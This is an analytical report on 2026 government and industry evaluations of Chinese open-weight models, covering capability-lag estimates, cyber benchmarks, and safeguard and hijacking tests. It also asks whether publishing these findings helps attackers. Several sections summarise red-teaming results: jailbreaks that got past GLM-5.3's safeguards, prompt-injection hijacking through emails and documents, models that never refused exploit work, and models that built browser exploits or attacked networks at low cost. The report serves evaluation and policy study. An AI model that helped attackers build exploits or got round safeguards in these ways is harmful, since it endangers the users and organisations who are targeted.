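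The 93% applies to a single task, but a benchmark mixes tasks that both models find easy with tasks that neither can solve. V4 scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, close to half, and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, well below 93%. The formula also assigns each model a single ability score, although V4 is much better at some subjects than others. The two models tied at 96% on one of the mathematics contests, which would be unlikely if they were 460 points apart in mathematics.

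### From points to months

CAISI converts a Chinese model's ability score into a lag in months by finding an earlier American model at the same level. For V4, that was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a trend line through each country's frontier models, which it defines as those that beat every earlier model from that country. From these lines it concluded that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

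DeepSeek's own technical report gave a much shorter lag. By its figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

The gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. GPT-5 must have scored close to V4's 800, since CAISI rated the two as similar. Opus 4.6, which came out six months after GPT-5, scored 999, and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in April 2026. The American models gained about 200 points in six months and then about 260 in less than three. A Chinese developer that stayed exactly eight months behind would still have seen the gap in points widen that spring.

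This may explain some of the disagreement over whether China is falling behind, since The Decoder based its claim of a widening gap on CAISI's chart. In the text of its report, CAISI claimed only an American lead of roughly eight months and did not say it was growing.

### Which subjects create the gap

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4's gap to GPT-5.5, in points |
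|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) | 39 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
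| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |

Almost all of the gap comes from cybersecurity, held-out coding and abstract reasoning. On the other six benchmarks, V4 was never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests.

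The mathematics results barely distinguish the models because the contests have become too easy. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so the difference between 96% and 99% is about two questions. Leaving out mathematics would therefore lengthen the estimated lag. Leaving out ARC-AGI-2 would probably shorten it. As the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, ARC-AGI-2 seems to carry as much weight as the three mathematics contests together. CAISI also scored its puzzles by its own method, the average over tasks, so its 46% is not comparable with the foundation's official scores.

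Some people suspect Chinese developers of training their models on public tests, or on material close to them. The Interconnects newsletter's *GLM-5.3* calls this "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model to the test until its scores no longer match its performance in real use. V4 scored 74% on the public coding benchmark and 44% on PortBench, the private one, but this is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on the answers. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability, scored 73% and 41%. PortBench separates all the models more sharply, whichever country they come from. Opus 4.6, for example, was two points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark and 18 behind on PortBench.

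### What critics can object to in the eight months

PortBench is secret, but it is only one of the three tests that create the gap. The ARC Prize Foundation controls ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI described CTF-Archive as public in its later report on GLM-5.2, so a sceptic can check part of the result without CAISI's help.

V4's 32% on CTF-Archive is an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges and used IRT to fill in the rest. IRT can do this because results from other models show how hard the remaining challenges are, but the estimate depends on the assumption that a single ability score predicts success on every challenge. CAISI did not report how many challenges V4 attempted. Its GLM-5.2 report repeated the 32% without a margin of error, although the other models' scores on that test had one.

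CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to the charge that it cherry-picked them for the overall score. This does not cover CAISI's chart comparing V4's results with DeepSeek's own claims, because the half showing CAISI's tests included only benchmarks on which V4 lagged. CAISI had also changed the benchmark suite by July.

The cost comparison uses only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. The two models are a fair match, with scores of 749 and 800, but one model is too few to judge V4's price against American prices in general.

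The token prices help explain why V4 was cheaper on some tests and more expensive on others. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, about a quarter less for output, and a fifth as much for input its service had already processed. An AI agent rereads its history at every step, so the low price for repeated text favours V4 on long jobs.

CAISI also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. Buyers pay for failed attempts too, and including them would count against whichever model fails more often. CAISI excluded PortBench from the cost comparison because its scores are not simply pass or fail, and ARC-AGI-2 because of a technical problem with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

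### UK AISI's cyber study

In July, UK AISI studied the narrower question of how far the best open-weight models were behind closed models at hacking. It chose DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 as probably the strongest open-weight models and compared them with closed models on two kinds of test.

One test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. It did so at all four levels of difficulty, though the expert level had only eight tasks. V4 matched Opus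 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI used these 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of earlier models. When it ran all 96 with 20 times the token budget, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

The other test was The Last Ones (TLO), the simulated corporate network. Its machines sit in four subnets, or separate sections of the network, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. The steps must be completed in order, so a model stuck on one step never reaches the later ones. UK AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens a run, and plotted the average number of steps completed against the tokens used.

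GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, where it stalled. It finished level with Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. The distinction matters because better software around the model might fix a planning problem without new training.

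V4 did worse, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. V4 was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on this test, so the headline range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 rather than V4. UK AISI treats TLO and its other simulated networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer simulated networks.

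The claim that the lag has shortened is harder to check. UK AISI compared its new range with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but it has not named those models or published their scores. The two ranges overlap, and the 2026 figures come from only two models. On the narrow tasks, both were closer to the frontier than any model in the earlier range, but V4's result on TLO falls well within that range.

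The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* used the lower figure in its headline, which compared open models with closed models' performance "from just four months ago." Two months earlier, the same outlet had reported that China was falling behind. Both headlines followed from the studies they described, which measured different things. CAISI tested one model across five domains, and UK AISI tested two models on hacking alone.

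### Cost and effort

UK AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker's budget is in money. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4. By UK AISI's estimates, a full run of TLO costs about 70 times as much with Opus 4.5 as with V4.

Extra attempts help much more when a model fails partly by chance than when it gets stuck at the same step every time. Kimi K3's failures seem to be partly chance, since it completed TLO once in ten tries but stopped far short on average. For some attackers, the practical lag is therefore shorter than the lag at equal token budgets, but nobody has measured by how much. UK AISI based its costs on the developers' advertised prices but did not run the open-weight models on the developers' own services, so actual costs may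 differ.

UK AISI expects that its setup slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, because it did not adapt its prompts or software to them. An attacker with the weights could do that, and could also train the model further on hacking tasks. CAISI used the same general-purpose agent software for all models and capped most agent tasks at one million weighted tokens, a measure that counts output fully and input at a discount. A fixed cap puts models that use more tokens at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* reports that GLM-5.3 produced 170 million tokens on the company's index, while the median model produced 72 million. If V4 and GLM-5.2 are similarly wordy, some of their failures may have come from running out of tokens.

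The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a bias in the other direction. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, he treats benchmark scores as a ceiling on how good an open model is, because almost everything the benchmarks leave out tends to be worse than the scores suggest. He still estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, before UK AISI published the same range. But his estimate covered only core tasks and set aside the model's missing features, its weaker generalisation and the existence of Anthropic's Mythos models. Both biases can be real, since a company that uses GLM-5.2 unmodified may get worse performance than its scores indicate, while a skilled attacker who adapts it may get better.

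### Estimates for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 in cyber. It did not express the lag in months, but GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, about six months after GPT-5.2 and four months after Opus 4.6. The Straits Times reported that CAISI estimated GLM-5.3's lag at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for GLM-5.3, using a cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

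| Chinese model | Tester | Test | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | TLO | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months, from release dates |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months, from release dates |
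| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | TLO | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | Not reported | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | Not reported | 6 to 7 months |

The two governments get closely matching results when they test the same skill. CAISI and UK AISI used different hacking tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. The lag grows on longer tasks. Irregular likewise found that GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind on long attacks.

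CAISI's overall figures for V4 and GLM-5.2 are not fully comparable because they are based on different benchmarks. The 15 benchmarks behind the GLM-5.2 figure cover four domains. They exclude ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 scored 33 points below GPT-5.5, and include ExploitBench, on which V4 was not tested. On seven of the eight recent benchmarks used for both Chinese models, their scores are within about two points of each other. Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may therefore come from the change of benchmarks.

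The disagreement over GLM-5.3 is partly about whether it has caught up with Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so a four-month lag would put it level with the best closed models of April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also see in GLM-5.3 the ability to build complete exploits without human help, which they first saw in Mythos Preview. A lag of six or seven months would put it level with the best closed models of January or February, which were much weaker at building such exploits. Irregular's results suggest an even longer lag. Help Net Security reported that Irregular saw a pattern of progress in GLM-5.3 that had first appeared in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was by then eight months old.

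These results can all be accurate, because a Chinese model can match Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits without matching it on every kind of attack. An index that combines many cyber tests will show a longer lag than a test of the Chinese model's strongest skill.

### Why general rankings move so quickly

The Artificial Analysis index, which The Decoder preferred to CAISI's, measures a different mix of skills. Its August 2026 version combined nine evaluations, including office work, banking tasks, scientific programming and a test of how often a model invents facts. None was devoted to hacking or abstract puzzles, where CAISI found much of V4's gap, so a steadier lag on this index does not contradict CAISI's result.

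Changes to the index make its scores hard to compare over time. GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August and ranked eighth of 181 models. That autumn, after the index's method changed, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If no Chinese model scored above 47, GLM-5.3's score had fallen by at least 13 points although the model had not changed.

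Even with a fixed method, the result depends on the date of the test. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index in July, shortly after its release, and ninth by the middle of September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies released new models in those two months. Testers usually examine a Chinese model soon after it comes out, when its developer is closest to the frontier.

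Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag could grow to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla had estimated for open-weight models in September. It cited tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation. The nine-month figure is a forecast that depends on how much those measures slow Chinese developers, so it is not directly comparable with CAISI's measured lag of eight months.

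### Release dates

All the measured lags count from release dates, but Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. It thinks the American companies very likely have unreleased models far better than anything Z.ai or Moonshot has. If so, the lag between released models understates how far behind the Chinese developers are.

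The lag should include the months that American models spend in private before release if the question is which country is better at building AI. Those months can be left out when judging the risk from criminals, who cannot use an unreleased model unless they steal it.

Choosing a date to count from is hard even for models that the public knows about. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Those defenders had about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. A hospital outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview in April, so it had less time to prepare with a model of that strength.

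## What the 2026 cyber and biology findings disclosed, and whether attackers could use them

In 2026 CAISI and UK AISI published cyber scores for named Chinese models and described how readily some of them assisted with hacking. CAISI also compared how readily models answered sensitive biology questions. These reports can help hospitals prepare, but attackers can read them too. How much an attacker gained depends on the level of detail, which ranges from disclosing only that a test took place (level 1) to including the harmful output (level 5), and on how much anyone could already learn by downloading the model.

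### GLM-5.2 and browser exploits

For each flaw in Chrome's V8 engine, ExploitBench gives the model the patch that fixes it. As its exploit gets further, the model captures up to 16 kinds of marker, called capability flags. CAISI's score is the share of available flags that a model captured across all 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%. If every flaw carries all 16 flags, that is an average of between three and four per flaw, compared with about nine for Mythos Preview (57.2%), between six and seven for GPT-5.5 (40.7%), and about six for Opus 4.8 (38.1%).

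A model earns the early flags just for reaching the flawed code or crashing the program, so 21.4% does not mean a one-in-five chance of breaking into Chrome. The flaws already have patches, so even a finished exploit works only against people who have not updated.

On CTF-Archive, CAISI's other cyber benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the puzzles, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GLM-5.2 39.3%. The two American models were close on these puzzles, but Mythos Preview was far ahead on browser exploits, so the best model for an attacker depends on the type of attack.

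CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and allowed each model 300 messages per flaw. CAISI published those settings, and Carnegie Mellon had already published the benchmark, so the disclosure reaches level 4. The settings are of little use to an attacker because CAISI tuned them to match the benchmark's public version.

### When GLM-5.2 refused and when it did not

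CAISI sent 30 cyber requests to GLM-5.2, each with a stated harmful or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. That jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's answers, so a criminal who copied a jailbreak from the internet would usually have got a worse answer.

CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work "in the absence of overtly malicious framing." Developers would find this hard to fix by training the model to refuse, because a security engineer checking whether a flaw is serious asks for the same work as an attacker.

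This finding is the closest thing in the GLM-5.2 report to the insights from adversarial testing that Canada's guidance would withhold. But CAISI didn't need a trick to obtain it. Anyone who gave the model such a task would have noticed within minutes that it cooperated, so withholding the finding would have protected very few people.

### Filters off for capability, on for safeguards

CAISI measured the capabilities of three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the providers' filters switched off. It ran the refusal and hijacking tests on the public versions of GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, with the filters on. The refusal training inside each model stayed active in both kinds of test. GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either, because someone running it on their own machines would not have any.

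Each choice suits its question, but both favour the American side. An attacker would want to compare GLM-5.2's 21.4% with GPT-5.5's score with its filters on, which CAISI did not publish. If the filters stop GPT-5.5 early in an exploit task, the weaker Chinese model is more useful to a criminal. Readers can work this out only by combining the capability scores with the refusal test, and the report's summary emphasises how far GLM-5.2 lags in capability.

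CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The omission makes little difference for exploit development, because the model had not refused anything, but it matters more for biology.

### Biology answers without a check on accuracy

CAISI's biology test uses a private set of sensitive questions to measure compliance and detail. Compliance is the share of answers that an AI grader scored as fully meeting the request. Detail is the percentage of relevant keywords from each question's marking guide that appear in the answer. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models, with or without a public jailbreak, and gave more detail. It complied less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

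CAISI notes that the test does not assess accuracy. An answer that used all the right terms but got the procedure wrong could earn full marks. The result is therefore evidence of how GLM-5.2 handles sensitive questions, not of whether the model would help anyone produce a pathogen.

UK AISI's December 2025 trends report, by contrast, tested whether protocols written with AI's help were feasible, but did not compare particular models. An attacker would want to know both which model answers and whether its answers work.

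CAISI's biology result is at level 3 because it compares named models on a named measure while the questions and answers stay private. The ranking still carries some risk, because it includes several Chinese models and so shows which of them refuses least. A trained biologist has little use for that information, and although a novice might use it, novices are the least able to tell a correct answer from a fluent but wrong one.

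### Public hijacking attacks and new ones

To test hijacking, CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried four malicious goals through each of these three routes. For each combination, it used a practice set to find the most effective of 31 public attacks, as a real attacker might, then tested that attack on new cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

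Attackers can also write new instructions, so CAISI used software that generates attacks tailored to each model and keeps the best. It ran this test five times on one goal and one route. Successful attacks on GLM-5.2 took more attempts than those on the other open-weight models, but fewer than those on the American closed models. The zero result covers attacks that were already public and does not show immunity to new ones.

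CAISI did not publish the new attacks, which are at level 5 because an attacker could have copied them directly. Its published findings are mostly discouraging for attackers, because they show that the public attacks in CAISI's collection are likely to fail on GLM-5.2.

### Kimi K3, four days before the weights were due

In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

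The institutes also published a table showing how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage of an exploit, which is more useful to both defenders and attackers than the percentage. Kimi K3 reached arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target, on none of them, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. GLM-5.2 did not reach it either, so Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 came entirely from intermediate stages. Someone who wanted a finished browser exploit would have gained nothing by switching between the two.

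The Last Ones (TLO), the simulated company network, gave a more worrying result. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 can therefore finish the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

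UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if directed to and given initial network access. This is probably the most useful conclusion for a criminal in any of the government reports, because it identifies a model, a type of victim and what the attacker must already have. It would also have been expensive for an outsider to establish, since the tests required a purpose-built network and runs of up to 100 million tokens. IT managers defending small companies need this information for the same reasons.

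The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop exploit work but gave no refusal rate, so the finding is at level 2. It was somewhat useful to an attacker using Moonshot's hosted service that week, and less useful after the weights were released.

### Two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24.4% (The Decoder's figure) in the joint assessment. If the second score was about as precise as the first, a three-point difference would arise by chance about once in fifty times, so the institutes probably changed something in the method.

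Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, the technical description that accompanies the weights, shows how such a difference can arise. Z.ai credits a model with every capability it reaches in any of three runs, so a model that gets two flags in one run and a third only in the next is credited with all three. Averaging the runs would give a lower score. Z.ai also ran the test in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, while CAISI used Inspect's basic agent.

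My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was also 24.4%. The match may be a coincidence, or Z.ai and the institutes may have used the same pooled scoring or taken the figure from the same source. Pooling is the most plausible explanation, but it is still a guess.

The joint assessment is marked as updated on 12 August, with no note of what changed. The main figures in The Decoder's July article, including the ExploitBench scores, the code-execution counts and the TLO results, match the updated version, so the update did not revise them. It also did not add an explanation for the two GLM-5.2 scores.

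### GLM-5.3 in four sets of tests

Z.ai itself published the first striking cyber scores for GLM-5.3 when it announced the model on 14 August. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and verify flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. By Z.ai's account, then, GLM-5.3 matched the best American model at finding flaws but was well behind it at turning them into attacks.

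The rise from 24.4% to 54.4% took two months, and Z.ai says it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 with more training. The Decoder had suggested in July that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, the filters on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open ones. GLM-5.3's improvement suggests that a developer can overcome this limit with enough training of its own. A test of an open-weight model as released can therefore understate what a well-funded group could make of it.

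CAISI's September finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far is at level 2, and so is the lag estimate that The Straits Times reported. Both came a month after Z.ai released its own scores.

Anthropic's tests, published on 29 September, were much more detailed. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is too small to show that either model is better. The number of attempts is ten times the number of flaws, so Anthropic presumably made ten attempts at each. The 50 successes could come from five flaws that GLM-5.3 exploited every time or from dozens that it exploited once or twice, which would matter to an attacker interested in one particular flaw.

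The comparison was with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model. Mythos 5 was already much stronger, as Z.ai's own figures show. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. This supports Anthropic's finding, although Z.ai's pooled scoring slightly inflates GLM-5.3's result.

On a second benchmark, which Anthropic keeps internal, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Z.ai is unlikely to have trained on these tasks, so the lower rate may mean that some of the model's skill is specific to well-known targets like V8, though the tasks may also be harder.

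Anthropic's researchers then worked with the models directly. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws and built a working exploit in eight hours. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A professional who knew which flaws to choose spent those 20 minutes, so the exploit would cost a beginner more.

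Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

In Irregular's tests, however, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 scenarios at least once, while leading closed models completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios differed, so the ratio between these results means little, but the gap is wide. GLM-5.3 can match Mythos Preview at writing a browser exploit and still fail to navigate a network after the break-in.

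Irregular's finding about memorised code may also apply to ExploitBench. The V8 flaws are public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included some published write-ups. If so, the score is a weaker measure of how well the model could exploit a flaw nobody has seen. Memorised exploits would still threaten anyone running an old version of Chrome, because they work as well as new ones.

Z.ai claimed in August that the ExploitBench score had more than doubled, which fits the result Japan's AI Safety Institute published in October, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

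### Where the findings fall on the five levels

| Finding | Publisher | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench | CAISI | 3 to 4 | Public benchmark, with settings and budget |
| GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit tasks | CAISI | 3 to 4 | Counts by model on public tasks |
| GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions than American models | CAISI | 3 | Rates by model, private questions |
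| No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 3 | Rates by model, new attacks withheld |
| Kimi K3 ran its own code on 0 of 41 flaws | UK AISI and CAISI | 3 to 4 | Counts for each stage on a public benchmark |
| Kimi K3 completed TLO once in ten attempts | UK AISI and CAISI | 3 to 4 | Steps, successes and budget, with an outline of the network |
| Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop exploit work | UK AISI and CAISI | 2 | General statement without a rate |
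| GLM-5.3 led open-weight models, about four months behind | CAISI, as The Straits Times reported | 2 | Verdict and lag |
| GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts | Anthropic, as Kumari reported | 3 to 4 | Counts, with the time and cost of one exploit |
| GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios | Irregular, as Help Net Security reported | 3 to 4 | Count, with an outline of what the model did |

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report and the joint Kimi K3 assessment contain no exploit code, jailbreak text or biology answers, so neither reaches level 5. The most specific information about what an attack with a Chinese model costs came from Anthropic, a private company that sells a competing product.

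### What a reader with bad intentions gained

A skilled criminal group gained very little from these findings. It could download the weights and run ExploitBench itself, and other rankings were available. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on 25 June that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI published its report three weeks later. An independent tester's post, *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, had already compared DeepSeek's V4 models with GLM 5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, on simulated break-ins. It also reported that two open-weight models together did better than either alone, which is more practical advice than CAISI or UK AISI has given.

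Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities before CAISI published its findings, so criminals who follow the field did not need CAISI to point the model out to them. Z.ai said the model had completed 105 exploit tasks within a two-hour budget, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. It also said that its work with Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, as My Big Plunge reported.

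Attackers may still trust a government verdict more than these earlier claims. Developers exaggerate and security companies want customers, so an attacker might doubt their claims until an official tester confirms them. "Most cyber-capable open-weight model" is also short enough for a headline, where a novice would see it. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and it remains even though the weights are open.

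A ranking helps attackers choose a better model, so the size of that hazard depends on how much better that model is than the one they would otherwise have used. In July, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 into a simulated network, on average, but completed no more browser exploits. By September the difference was large, since GLM-5.3 could complete exploits that GLM-5.2 could not, but Z.ai had already been advertising the improvement for a month.

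The institutes probably added the most to public knowledge with their evaluation of Kimi K3. They published before anyone outside Moonshot could download the model, and their main result came from a test that few outsiders could repeat. But they also found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the best models. This would have given an attacker who could get access to a stronger model a reason to use that one instead.

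Defenders can use the same models. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced cyber tools, instead of a few companies controlling them. The critics they cite reply that safeguards are harder to enforce after people download and alter a model. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how fast defenders act. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted organisations given Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers can no longer use those flaws once the software's owners fix them and users install the updates. If a model can build an exploit for a published flaw overnight for about $20, users have much less time to install the update.

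The cyber findings were therefore worth publishing on balance, because most of what they offered an attacker was already available. The case for publishing the biology ranking is weaker. Few outsiders can judge whether a model's answers about pathogens are correct, and few defenders can use the knowledge that one model answers more pathogen questions than another. CAISI could have told the public that GLM-5.2's biology safeguards were weaker than those of American models and shared the comparison among Chinese models only with governments and the companies that host the models.

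### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions were breached within days. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote in its November investigation that the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, but their tools also work without permission.

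The committee attributes this account to "public reports" and does not present the link as its own forensic finding. Its investigation focused on American use of Chinese models and drew on document requests to three American companies, briefings (some of them classified), and discussions with AI developers and security executives. The committee also uses the story to support a policy argument, presenting South Korea as an "early warning" in a report that recommends building an American alternative. None of this casts doubt on the breaches themselves, but the model's part in them is much less certain.

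"A DeepSeek model" could mean anything from R1 to V4 Pro, and these differ greatly in ability. A tool of this kind might also let the model plan and carry out a whole attack, or use it only to write scripts while a person makes the decisions. If the model ran the attacks, the breaches would be serious evidence that UK AISI's simulations underestimate the danger, because V4 Pro performed poorly on The Last Ones, and banks should be harder targets than an undefended test network. If the model only wrote scripts, an experienced criminal might have succeeded with almost any capable model.

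There is no evidence that the attacker chose the model because of a government report, and the choice suggests otherwise. By the time of the breaches, CAISI had named GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model and its weights had been available for about a month, so an attacker following CAISI's ranking would have picked it instead.

The attacker may have chosen DeepSeek for its price. UK AISI estimated in July that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost far less with V4 Pro than with GLM-5.2, so a reader of that study might have picked the cheaper model and made many more attempts. But the attacker is at least as likely to have used whichever model came with the tool, in which case published scores played no part in the choice.

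## What developers, users and governments did after publication

Unlike attackers, who have no reason to explain why they picked a model, companies and governments usually give reasons for their decisions. Those reasons offer a way to look for effects of the reports without assuming that the reports caused whatever came later.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai changed its behaviour most visibly. It had published no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2, which CAISI noted in July. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 with scores on three cyber benchmarks, extra safeguards and a two-week wait before anyone could download the weights.

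Z.ai's stated reasons concerned its own model, though a company answering its critics might have done the same. My Big Plunge reported that, according to Z.ai, the model's hacking skills had improved faster than expected as the company expanded post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a base model at particular tasks. KIberblick's German article *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) quotes the model card, which puts the largest gains "further up the exploitation chain", in the steps that turn a flaw into a working attack. The explanations that Axios and the broadcaster CNA relay do not mention CAISI or any other government tester either.

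The model card describes the ability as "emergent", meaning that it appeared without anyone aiming for it. However, Axios reported that Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, so only the size of the improvement may have been a surprise to the company.

The simplest explanation for Z.ai publishing the new scores is that they were good. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was unimpressive, whereas GLM-5.3, by Z.ai's own figures, slightly outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws. CNA described the launch as a challenge to Anthropic, which offers Mythos only to vetted organisations. But Z.ai adopted part of Anthropic's approach by reserving its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme.

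CAISI's report may have had more influence on the safeguards. According to CNA, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It intended these measures to distinguish attacks from bug-fixing, teaching and authorised testing. CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2 did this poorly, but Z.ai could have found the same problem in its own tests.

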